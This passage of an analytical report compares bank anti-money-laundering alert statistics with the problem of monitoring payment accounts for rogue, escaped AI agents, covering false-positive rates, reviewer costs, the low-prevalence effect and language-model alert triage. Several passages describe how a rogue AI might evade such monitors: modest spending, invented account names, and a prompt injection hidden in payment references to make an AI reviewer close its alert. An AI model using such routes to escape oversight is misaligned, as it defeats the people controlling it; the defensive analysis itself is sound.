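Part of the spread comes from the definition of a false alert. By the Bank Policy Institute's figures, about 90% of alerts were false if that means staff closed them at the first look, and 96% if it means they didn't end in a SAR. The popular claim fits the survey quite well under either definition. But both definitions depend on whether a bank employee was suspicious enough to go further, and nobody checked whether the customer was actually laundering money.

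### From a report to an investigation

Surveyed banks that tracked law enforcement inquiries reported that a median of 4% of their SARs led to one. Multiplying this by the 4% of alerts that led to SARs gives 0.16%, or one alert in 625. The result is rough because the alert figure is a total for all 19 banks, while the inquiry figure is a median for some of them.

It also leaves out most of the ways investigators use a SAR. An investigator can read one in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data that year, by users at 464 agencies and by federal partners with their own copies of the data. The 4% therefore probably understates the share of SARs that somebody reads, although a search can find nothing useful.

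European estimates are similar. In 2017 Europol, the European Union's police agency, found that about 10% of the reports reaching national authorities were likely to be immediately useful to investigators. The rest were stored for possible later use. The same year, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, interviewed past and present heads of the national offices that receive these reports. According to the National Law Review, they consistently said that 80% to 90% of the reports had no operational value to active investigations. Former senior police officials interviewed for a later study by the institute estimated that only 1% to 2% were immediately useful. Most of these figures are informed guesses because, as Redhead points out, the authorities don't usually trace what happens to a report.

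Dutch banks and other firms report "unusual" transactions to a government office, FIU-the Netherlands, which decides which are suspicious enough to pass to the police and other services. According to its *2025 Annual review* (2026), it received over 3 million reports in 2025 and declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, about 3%, which it grouped into 15,068 files.

This 3% describes a later step than the American 4%, since the firms had already decided to report. However, Dutch law also requires reports that involve no suspicion, such as those on any credit card payment above €15,000. These automatic reports made up 60% of the total but only about 13% of the transactions that the office declared suspicious. About 7% of the reports based on someone's judgement were therefore declared suspicious, compared with about 0.7% of the automatic ones.

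The 3% also depends on what the police already know. Just over half of the suspicious transactions, 47,047, were labeled that way because they involved people investigators already considered suspects. Another 7,451 came from requests by investigators with open cases. The office's own investigations accounted for the remaining 37,545, or a little over 1% of the reports received.

Changes in reporting rules also affect the totals. Credit card firms filed 10,771 reports in 2023, more than 420,000 in 2024 and about 191,000 in 2025, mainly because the Dutch central bank had told them to report all fraud, including past cases. In Germany, the number of reports reached a record in 2025 while the authorities passed on fewer analyses, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026).

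### From a report to a conviction

US institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025. FinCEN states that in the same year the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank filings, and 2,795 FBI subjects with such ties were convicted. That is about one conviction for every 1,700 SARs. If banks still reviewed 25 alerts for each SAR, there was about one conviction for every 43,000 alerts.

These ratios give a sense of scale but are not conversion rates. A case can be linked to a SAR or to a routine report of a large cash transaction, and the FBI may have found the filing long after it opened the case. People convicted in 2025 may appear in SARs from several years earlier. The count also excludes every other agency.

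In 2022, 971 defendants charged under US money-laundering laws were found guilty and 647 had their charges dismissed, according to *Better Information Needed on Effectiveness of Federal Efforts* (2024), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Institutions filed 4.3 million SARs that year, or about 4,400 for each guilty defendant. But SARs may have played no part in many of those cases, and the count of guilty defendants leaves out convictions for other crimes, such as drug dealing, that SARs helped to secure. The GAO found that no government-wide data exist on the results of these investigations, so nobody can properly calculate how many SARs lead to a conviction.

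| Step | Ratio | Source and year of data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to case | about 1 in 10 | derived from Bank Policy Institute, 2017 | combines two groups of banks |
| Case to SAR | 42% | 13 banks in the same survey | banks' own estimates |
| Alert to SAR | 4% | Bank Policy Institute, 2017 | SARs include fraud, alerts do not |
| SAR to inquiry | median 4% | Bank Policy Institute, 2017 | misses use through the database |
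| SAR to FBI conviction | 1 per 1,700 | FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | a tie to a filing need not mean that it helped |

### Why these ratios are not precision

Measuring precision requires knowing which customers are criminals. The banks' 4% is the share of alerts that staff found suspicious enough to report. Some of the customers they reported were innocent, and some whose alerts they dismissed were presumably guilty.

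A bank can also change its ratio without getting better at finding criminals. If it filed a SAR on every alert, the ratio would be 100%. Raising the alert threshold would also raise the ratio, but the bank would miss more crime. FinCEN has fined banks that capped alerts to match their staffing.

The conviction figures have the opposite problem, because they treat every SAR that has not led to a conviction as worthless. A SAR may go unread for years until its subject turns up in another case. One conviction can also draw on many filings. FinCEN gives annual awards for investigations that made good use of bank reports, and the 37 cases nominated in fiscal 2025 involved 16,172 reports and 96 convictions. That is about 168 reports per conviction, in cases that agencies had chosen as successes. Some of the 168 may not have been useful, but it would be wrong to count 167 of them as false alarms.

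None of the ratios includes the crime that banks miss. Redhead cites estimates that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year and that the authorities recover less than 1% of the proceeds of crime. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the authorities can fail to recover money even after a bank has reported it. Still, the estimates make it unlikely that the monitoring systems have high recall.

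A monitor for rogue AI could produce a misleading ratio in the same way. In the running example, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 raises about 10,000 false alerts and 8 true ones. Suppose reviewers find 400 of the flagged accounts odd enough to report to the authorities. About 4% of alerts then lead to a report, as at the banks, but at most 8 of the 400 reports, or 2%, concern a rogue AI. If there were no rogue accounts, the reviewers might still report about 400.

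### The dispute over the value of SARs

Anthony (2026) argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that the whole system fails. Anthony works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that regards the reports as unconstitutional searches. The 28.7 million figure covers every type of report that financial firms filed in fiscal 2025, and three-quarters of these were routine reports of large cash transactions. The 275 is an estimate of how many criminal investigations by the IRS, the US tax authority, began with a report. Anthony also divides the FBI's 5,957 arrests by all 28.7 million reports to get a success rate of 0.02%.

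Anthony's figure of 275 rests on misreading FinCEN's 11.7% as the share of tax investigations opened in the year that began with a SAR. FinCEN states that 11.7% began with a bank filing of any kind, and that 89.3% of those began with a SAR. On Anthony's assumption of 2,631 investigations, about 308 began with some filing and about 275 with a SAR. The comparison with 28.7 million reports is a bigger problem, because those reports were available to hundreds of agencies, while the investigations were by only one.

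Banks make the narrower complaint that most suspicious activity reports (SARs) have limited value to investigators. Court (2026) made it to a congressional committee on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute, in *Testimony of John Court*. Banks report too much because they can be punished for failing to report something. A bank has to file a SAR if it can't work out the lawful purpose of a transaction, even when it has no particular crime in mind. Bank examiners aren't allowed to know how investigators use SARs, so they can't give a bank credit for a valuable one.

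Banks have an interest in filing fewer SARs, since each one takes 21 hours of work by their own estimate and 2 by FinCEN's, according to SIFMA's *Reports by Financial Institutions of Suspicious Transactions and FinCEN Form 111* (2024). But Court's point about incentives is persuasive regardless of who makes it, since banks are penalized for failing to file a report but seldom for filing a useless one.

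Investigators value the reports more highly. The IRS (2026) searched bank filings in 94% of its criminal cases in fiscal 2025, and the main subject appeared in at least one filing in almost 89% of its investigations. In FinCEN's own survey of about 1,400 users, 90% thought the data helped them find new leads. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful, and the GAO found response rates of between 2% and 10% in FinCEN's earlier surveys.

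GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Law Enforcement Use of Bank Secrecy Act Reports* (2020) presents a better survey, which covered 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points or less. More than 72% had used bank filings in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new subjects or expand an ongoing case.

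The IRS's 89% is only the numerator of a likelihood ratio. The denominator is the chance that a comparable person who is not under investigation appears in a filing. With 21.5 million cash reports a year, that chance may be high for anyone who runs a cash business. About 67% of the IRS's main subjects had a cash report, but a restaurant owner who pays all their tax might well have one too.

The 89% and the 11.7% are compatible because bank filings seldom start a tax investigation, but investigators usually find some once they have a suspect. Investigators use the filings mainly as an archive for looking up people they already suspect.

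A Dutch case shows how much the other evidence matters. Three banks reported several dozen transactions by two healthcare companies, mostly because of the many cash withdrawals. FIU-the Netherlands combined the reports with a suspect's criminal record, oddities in payroll tax data and a liquidator's finding that two of the people involved had committed fraud. Labour inspectors later arrested several people on suspicion of laundering over €1 million. The banks' reports were useful, but on their own they showed little more than unusually frequent cash withdrawals.

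An archive is less useful than a source of leads in a search for rogue AI. A developer that already knew a copy of its model was running elsewhere could use an archive to find out what the copy had bought, but the archive wouldn't help anyone discover the copy.

### Searching for terrorists

Money laundering and tax fraud are more common than rogue accounts, but terrorism is closer in rarity. FinCEN reports that in fiscal 2025, 636 SARs named 279 subjects of the FBI's international terrorism investigations. The United States has more than 250 million adults, so those subjects amount to about one adult per million, close to the base rate in the running example.

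The 636 SARs were about one in 7,500 of the year's total. At 25 alerts per SAR, about one alert in 190,000 would have led to one of them, which is in the same range as the weaker AI detectors described earlier. Most of the banks' rules look for other crimes, so a rule aimed at terrorism would presumably do better. But the figure overstates the banks' success at finding terrorists, since being the subject of an investigation doesn't make someone a terrorist, and the FBI may have been investigating many of the 279 before any bank filed a SAR.

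The same data suggest that recall may be low for terrorism. The FBI had linked only 15.1% of its active international terrorism investigations to a SAR or a cash report, compared with 38.8% of its complex financial crime investigations and 47.6% of those into organised drug crime. This would make sense if people planning attacks buy little that looks strange. A rogue AI that kept its spending modest might be equally hard to notice, and the bank would have no duty to file if the amount was below $5,000.

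When a bank does catch a terrorism suspect, it may be because it knew exactly what to look for. In March 2025 Dutch investigators arrested a man on suspicion of financing terrorism with bitcoin, after a crypto exchange reported that he had sent coins to wallet addresses with suspected links to terrorist organisations. The addresses were already under suspicion, so the exchange didn't have to infer anything from his pattern of spending.

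Banks also screen customers and payments against an official list of people under government sanctions. In the Bank Policy Institute survey, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or four in ten million, and some banks found no true matches among their customers. Searching for something this rare is workable because a clerk can compare a flagged customer's details with the list entry and determine whether they match. No such list exists for rogue AI, and even if one did, an AI that opened an account under an invented name would not be on it.

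### The false-positive rate needed to match the banks

In the running example, the 8 true alerts would be 4% of all alerts if there were 200 alerts in total, 192 of them false. With 9,999,990 legitimate accounts, 192 false alerts is a false-positive rate of about 1.9 in 100,000, or 1 in 52,000. The next table shows this calculation for other bank ratios.

| Bank ratio to match | Total alerts | False-positive rate |
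|---|---|---|
| 14% (retail alerts that end in a SAR) | 57 | 5 in a million |
| 4% (all alerts that end in a SAR) | 200 | 1.9 in 100,000 |
| 0.2% (markets alerts that end in a SAR) | 4,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 0.16% (alerts that lead to an inquiry) | 5,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

A monitor would therefore need a false-positive rate about 470 times lower than the 0.9% of the best AI judge in the earlier table just to match the apparent precision of an ordinary bank's monitor. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised alerts at about the required rate, but that rate was per session, and the monitor could read the agents' full transcripts.

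Banks can reach a precision of 4% with much cruder detectors because what they look for is far more common. The 19 banks in the survey had about 2.36 million customers they classed as high-risk. A median of roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3% were the subject of law enforcement follow-up. If that 0.3% were the real criminals and a detector caught 80% of them, it could wrongly flag 5.8% of the other high-risk customers and still have a precision of 4%. Rogue accounts are 3,000 times rarer, so a detector for them needs a false alarm rate 3,000 times lower to reach the same precision.

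Banks also have past cases to learn from. FinCEN estimated that US institutions reviewed about 5.6 million new cases in 2019, reporting 2.3 million and closing 3.2 million without a report. A bank can test a new rule on its own past cases before switching it on. The developers of a monitor for rogue AI would have no confirmed cases.

However, the banks' cases are less informative than their number suggests. They record reviewers' decisions, so a model trained on them learns to predict which alerts reviewers find suspicious. Banks would need feedback from investigators to learn which customers were guilty, and they seldom get it. In all seven group interviews the GAO held with representatives of banks, casinos and other firms, participants asked for more feedback on whether their SARs had been useful.

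### Why card fraud is easier to learn from

A compliance specialist quoted by Redhead said that in fraud cases the customer rings the bank, whereas "launderers don't leave a calling card". The owner of a stolen card, for example, sees a strange purchase on the statement and complains, which tells the bank that the payment was fraudulent even if its detector raised no alert. Such complaints let the bank count its false alarms and misses, and so measure precision and recall on real payments.

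The number of complaints also makes a large difference. Suppose a card company handles a billion payments a year, one in 10,000 is fraudulent, and victims report nine in ten of the frauds. The company then gets 90,000 confirmed examples of fraud a year. If its detector has 80% recall, it can reach 4% precision with a false-positive rate of about 1 in 520, and 50% precision with a rate of about 8 in 100,000. Both rates are 100 times higher than those required in the search for rogue accounts, and the company can check within months whether it has achieved them.

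Victims don't report every theft. In 2025, criminals posing as staff of a Dutch crypto exchange persuaded customers to move their coins to "safe" wallets. The first estimate of the losses was about €500,000, but when FIU-the Netherlands analysed the transactions, the losses in the reports alone were four times as high. It noted that few people report cryptocurrency losses. A detector trained only on complaints would have classified many of these thefts as ordinary transfers.

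A rogue AI might prompt no complaints. If it earned money from freelance work and spent it on rented servers, its clients would get their work and the server company would get paid. If it stole the money instead, a victim might complain, but the bank would record the case as fraud by a person. The provider would probably learn what was using the account only if somebody who already knew about the AI, such as its developer, told it.

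## When there are too many false alerts to be useful

Banks keep reviewing alerts even though only about 4% of them lead to a report, so a monitor can be worth running even when most of its alerts are false. It stops being useful if staff can't get through the alerts, if reviewing them costs more than the harm it prevents would, or if reviewers dismiss the true alerts along with the false ones. In the running example, staffing and cost are smaller problems for the detector with a 1% false-positive rate than one might expect. Its worst problem may be that reviewers would overlook the eight true alerts among 100,000 false ones.

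### How many reviewers the alerts would need

Large US banks spend 21.41 staff hours for each SAR they file, according to a survey of 15 of them by the Bank Policy Institute (2024). Each bank divided the yearly hours of all staff who review alerts, investigate cases, draft reports or check their quality by the number of SARs it filed. The figure includes time spent on alerts that didn't lead to a SAR, but not time spent designing the monitoring system. If a bank reviews 25 alerts for each SAR, as in the 2017 survey, it spends about 51 minutes on each alert.

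This estimate is very rough. The 25 comes from an older survey of a different group of banks, and the hour is an average of many quick dismissals and a few long investigations. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that a first look at an alert takes 20 minutes, which fits the estimate. At that rate, 25 first looks take about 8 hours, which leaves 13 hours for investigating two or three cases and writing one report. FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours per SAR would mean only five minutes per alert, but banking associations object that this figure leaves out the review of alerts, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor.

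The next table counts only false alerts. It assumes that each takes an hour to review and that a reviewer works 1,500 hours a year (250 days of six productive hours).

| False-positive rate | False alerts per search | Reviewers for one search a year | Reviewers for a search every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 67 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 7 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 240 |
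| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | under 1 | 24 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | under 1 | 2 |

Even a detector with a 1% false-positive rate is manageable if the search runs once a year. It would need 67 reviewers, and a large bank might employ that many without much difficulty. Daily searches with the same detector would need 24,000 reviewers. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for a team of ordinary size to review all the alerts.

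However, checking each alert may take far longer than an hour. A bank's reviewer only has to decide whether a payment looks suspicious, while someone looking for rogue AI has to find out what is operating the account, which could mean contacting the owner, the agent's hosting company and the model's developer. At 20 hours per alert, a single search with the 1% detector would need about 1,300 people.

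Some real detectors would raise more alerts than any team could review. The Rwandan paper compares a machine-learning model with a set of rules. The model would raise about 255 alerts a day, enough work for 12 to 14 analysts. The rules would raise about 533,000 a day and, on the paper's assumptions, need nearly 30,000 analysts. A real team could review only a sample of those alerts.

### U.S. Bank's limit on alerts

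When a company has more alerts than its reviewers can handle, it can hire more reviewers, improve the detector or suppress some alerts. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, suppressed alerts for years, and its prosecution produced an unusually detailed record. Most of that record is in a *Statement of Facts* that the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York wrote and the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in 2018.

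From 2004 the bank used software that scored every transaction for how unusual it was for the customer. On the vendor's advice, it set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of flagging everything above a certain level of risk. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though it was growing. It also ran 22 separate rules and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. For much of this time it had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, a report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, perhaps with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

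The bank knew that it was missing suspicious activity, because its staff regularly investigated a small sample of cases that fell just short of the threshold. By October 2009, 17 of 47 such cases had led to a SAR (36%, though an internal memo put it at 26%). In 2011 the share averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules that staff tested. The bank was ignoring cases that were much more likely to lead to a SAR than the typical alert at a large bank. It lacked the staff to investigate more of them, and in April 2012 it stopped the tests. When a new compliance officer ordered an end to the cap on scored alerts, staff replaced it with a score threshold that still produced about 500 alerts a month.

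Under a later settlement with its regulator, the bank re-examined six months of transactions for each failing. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 SARs, covering about $719 million. The rate of about one SAR for every 11 alerts was much lower than in the bank's own tests, presumably because the tests sampled only cases just under the threshold. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) attributed 1,528 of the late SARs to suppressed alerts.

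The parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty and faced two felony charges, which prosecutors offered to drop after two years of good conduct, according to the press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. Penalties from all four agencies involved totaled $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The penalties also covered other failings, such as not reporting a customer who ran an illegal lending business, so they don't show what the caps alone would have cost. But FinCEN noted that it had already told banks it considered caps based on staffing reckless.

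According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, argues that a system that aims for 100% recall is likely to be ineffective.

A company searching for rogue AI might have no legal duty to review every alert, but it would be just as tempted to set the threshold by the size of its staff. It would also learn much less than U.S. Bank did from testing below the threshold. The bank learned a lot from 47 cases because a third were suspicious. In the running example, even if both rogue accounts the detector misses were among the 100,000 accounts just below the threshold, a random sample of 47 would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including either.

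Having few analysts matters less when the detector reliably ranks true cases first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. When a machine-learning model replaced the bank's fixed rules, the share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to 89%. Monthly alerts also rose, from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month.

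So many of OCBC's alerts are confirmed that the bank could probably find more mules by hiring more analysts and lowering the threshold. But mules are common enough to fill the top of its list, and the bank had 1,680 labelled examples to train its model on, while the developers of a monitor for rogue AI have none.

### When an alert is worth the cost of opening it

A team large enough to review every alert may still not be worth paying for. Let c be the cost of reviewing an alert, q the precision and H the harm that a reviewer averts by finding a rogue account. Opening an alert is worthwhile on average when:

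q × H > c

Suppose a review costs $50, for about an hour of a reviewer's time, and finding a rogue account prevents $1 billion of harm. Reviewing alerts is then worth the cost if the detector's precision is higher than $50 divided by $1 billion, or one true alert in 20 million. About one in 12,500 of the 1% detector's alerts is true, so each review prevents an average of about $80,000 of harm.

The main argument for tolerating very low precision when the possible harm is catastrophic is that checking false alerts takes little effort compared with the harm of missing a real threat. This holds even if the detector is poor. Airports X-ray every bag, although almost none contains a bomb, because a search takes little effort and a bomb could kill everyone on the aircraft. By the same reasoning, a payment company would be wrong to reject a detector solely because 99.99% of its alerts were false.

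The harm figure is made up, so the next table shows how large the harm per rogue account would have to be to justify the cost of the reviews. This is the cost of reviewing every alert divided by the number of rogue accounts found.

| What the reviewers open | Total cost | Rogue accounts found | Break-even harm per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, false-positive rate 1% | $5 million | 8 | $625,000 |
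| Alerts, 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | 8 | $63,000 |
| Alerts, 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | 8 | $6,300 |
| Alerts, 1 in 100,000 | $5,400 | 8 | $675 |
| Every account, no detector | $500 million | 10 | $50 million |

If each rogue account found averts $1 billion, as in the last row, the company should check all 10 million accounts, since it would spend $500 million to avert $10 billion. Even checking accounts at random would be worthwhile, because one in a million accounts is rogue, well above the break-even rate of one in 20 million. This calculation would justify checking every account without a detector, so it can't show that a particular detector is any good.

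A defender could accept this conclusion, as airports do for bags. But reviewing every account would take about 6,700 reviewers a year, and they would look into the affairs of 10 million customers, nearly all of whom have given no cause for suspicion. A better reply is that the detector matters when the harm is smaller. After reviewers open the 1% detector's alerts, two rogue accounts remain among the other 9.9 million, and finding them would cost $495 million, or nearly $250 million each. If the harm per account is between $625,000 and $250 million, it is therefore worth reviewing the alerts but not the unflagged accounts.

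Valuing a true alert at $1 billion also assumes that the rogue account would lead to a disaster, that a reviewer would recognise it, and that closing it would stop the AI, which could have other accounts. If each of these has a one in ten chance, a true alert averts an average loss of $1 million. An alert from the 1% detector is then worth about $80, not much more than the $50 cost of reviewing it. If there were only one rogue account instead of ten, the alert would be worth about $8.

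Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that an AI that escaped control might also do far more than $1 billion of damage. But anyone who is free to choose the harm can justify any detector. At $1 trillion, one true alert in 20 billion would be enough to justify it, which is 2,000 times rarer than a single rogue account among the 10 million. The break-even figures are a better basis for discussion, because people may reasonably disagree about whether finding a rogue account is worth $1 billion, but most would probably agree that it is worth more than $675.

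The formula also leaves out the cost to customers. Suppose reviewers wrongly freeze 2% of the legitimate accounts they look at, and each freeze costs the customer $5,000 in missed payments and lost business. This raises the average cost of a false alert from $50 to $150. The 1% detector would then cost 2,000 customers a total of $10 million, twice what the company spends on reviews. If the company froze every flagged account automatically, customers would lose $500 million.

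These costs are small compared with $8 billion of averted harm, but they fall on people who had no say in the decision. The company may also ignore them, because it pays for the reviews but not for the customers' losses. Banks already do something similar. Court told Congress that pressure from examiners leads banks to label everyday customers "high risk" and often to close their accounts. The company could reduce the harm by freezing accounts only after a review, limiting how long freezes last, and compensating customers who turn out to be legitimate.

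At the banks' rate, reviewers could instead produce about 4,700 SARs in the 100,000 hours that the 1% detector requires. The value of these reports is disputed, but some help to catch criminals who certainly exist. The company could hire more people instead of diverting its current reviewers, but experienced investigators can be hard to keep. U.S. Bank lost some to competitors that paid better.

Even with new staff, the company should compare the reviews with the best other use of the money, which for the 1% detector is probably building a better detector. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would save $4.5 million and 90,000 hours per search while finding the same eight accounts. The expected-value argument shows that alerts can be worth reviewing even when precision is low, but it is a poor reason to stop improving the detector.

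### Reviewers who stop seeing what they are looking for

These calculations assume that a reviewer who opens a rogue account usually recognises it, or fails at some fixed rate. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

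The low-prevalence effect has held up well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets. Their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changes. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller than the reported average.

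A reviewer sees only the accounts that the detector flags, so the relevant measure of rarity is precision, the share of alerts that are true. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 7.4% of alerts are true, which is somewhat more than in most of the experiments. With a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.008% of alerts are true, and a reviewer who handled 1,500 alerts a year would see a true one about every eight years.

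Few experiments have tested targets that appear less than 1% of the time. The best evidence comes from Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which used data on millions of searches in an airport-screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found those 30 items in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Game players have less at stake than professional reviewers, but the true alerts from the 1% detector would be almost 20 times rarer than the 0.15% cutoff for these items.

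If reviewers recognised only 27% of the rogue accounts they opened, they would find about two of the eight that the detector flagged, and the search's recall would fall from 80% to about 22%. If they missed 30%, as in the 2005 experiment, they would find between five and six.

Spending an hour on an account's history is quite different from glancing at an X-ray, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses are hasty responses, which people correct if they get the chance. A reviewer can reopen a file, at least until the next one arrives. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and gave their explanation in the title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Mind wandering seems more likely than haste to affect people who read payment records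 all day.

Feedback also matters, and bank reviewers get little of it. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Without feedback, the effect largely disappeared in several recent search experiments, and in some classification tasks it reversed, so that people began to count borderline cases as targets. Reviewers who never learn what was behind an account might therefore miss fewer rogue ones than the experiments with feedback suggest, but they might also start reporting ordinary customers.

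Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to prevent these misses, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students searching for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Real targets appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When 50 planted targets with feedback were mixed in, the students found more of the real ones,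 and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that was planted more often.

That is a serious limitation when nobody knows what the real target looks like. Reviewers would learn from planted accounts to notice whatever the designers imagined a rogue AI would do, and might overlook everything else. The method may also add little to other precautions. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people check each image.

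Planting cases also takes a lot of reviewing time if false alerts are very common. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 108 alerts, and the company would have to add only about three planted cases to make one alert in ten a target. For the 1% detector it would need about 11,000, which would take 11,000 hours to review. Planting a few hundred cases would still be worthwhile in either search, because it would show what share of simulated rogue accounts the reviewers miss.

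### Reviews by language models

A language model can review an alert for far less than $50, and if it judges each alert separately, a long run of false ones shouldn't make it less accurate. If each review cost 50 cents, reviewing the 1% detector's alerts from daily searches would cost about $18 million a year instead of $1.8 billion. The model's mistakes, rather than the number of reviewers, would then limit the search.

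*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) measured those mistakes on money-laundering alerts. Real bank data are confidential, so the study mainly used 20,000 synthetic alerts modelled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. Each system had to decide which alerts to escalate for a fuller investigation.

| System | Share of escalated alerts that were suspicious | Share of suspicious alerts escalated |
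|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 18% | 78% |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% |
| Model of the transaction network | 46% | 71% |
| Language model with evidence and checks | 53% | 75% |

On its own, the language model missed 40% of the suspicious alerts and did worse than a conventional machine-learning model. The best system made the language model cite bank policy, customer records and similar past cases, then changed key facts to see whether the model's decision changed with them. It was much more precise than the rules but still missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts. At that rate, six of the eight true alerts in the running example would be left for a human to examine. The precision figures don't apply to a search for much rarer targets.

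In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a computer security study, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded company network, 225 of which came from attacks. Each agent had to search the network's logs and then dismiss or escalate the alert. Five standard agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attacks.

The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence of innocence. When their searches found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. This would be dangerous in a search for rogue AI, because an account in an invented name may have no history to find. Asking an agent to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

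Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attacks and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. These figures imply that it wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would reduce the 1% detector's 100,000 false alerts to about 1,200 for people to review.

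However, the test was easier than the results suggest. Two detection rules, both triggered by failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms, a better result than the new system's. Attacks also made up 18% of the alerts, a far higher share than rogue accounts would.

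Language models do better when the question has an answer they can check. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested them on matching names and addresses to entries on the US government's blacklist. Compared with the best conventional matching software, the models cut false positives by 92% and raised the detection rate by 11%. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield proposed using them only for uncertain matches, which reduced the running time by 45% without losing accuracy. Speed would matter less in a search for rogue AI, because a review of flagged accounts can take longer than a payment check, but the models would have no list to compare the accounts with.

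Companies that sell AI reviewers report much better results. FinTech Global's *Hawk's AI agent matches analyst accuracy in AML reviews* describes a test in which an agent escalated every alert that a payment company's analysts had confirmed and recommended closing 98% of those they had dismissed. The company used its analysts' past decisions as the correct answers, so the agent would have scored well for repeating their mistakes.

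OCBC gives its language model a smaller role. A conventional model scores the customers, the language model explains each score in plain words, and an analyst decides. Zhang and colleagues report that analysts found the alerts easier to work through this way. This saves some time on each alert, but the bank still needs enough analysts to open them all.

If the AI reviewer closes alerts itself, its misses are hard to discover, because nobody looks at a closed alert again. Its misses may also be less varied than those of human analysts, since copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. A rogue AI that got one account past the reviewer could therefore probably get others past it in the same way. It could also hide a prompt injection in the text that account holders supply for payment records, such as references and business descriptions, which might cause the reviewer to close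 the alert.

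## How second checks and narrower searches raise precision

A reviewer who opens an alert is running a second test on the account that triggered it. A payment company could also add another automatic test, wait to see whether the account raises more alerts, search fewer accounts, or start from an account that somebody already suspects. In theory, these methods can raise precision enormously, but most of them help much less if the legitimate accounts that trigger one test also trigger the next.

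### A second check on every alert

Suppose a check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Among the 10 million accounts of the running example, it flags 9 of the 10 rogue ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is 0.09%. The company then runs a second check with the same error rates on the flagged accounts. If the two checks are independent, about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones remain, and precision rises to 45%. Together the checks have a false-positive rate of one in a million, and no developer is close to building a single detector with a rate that low.

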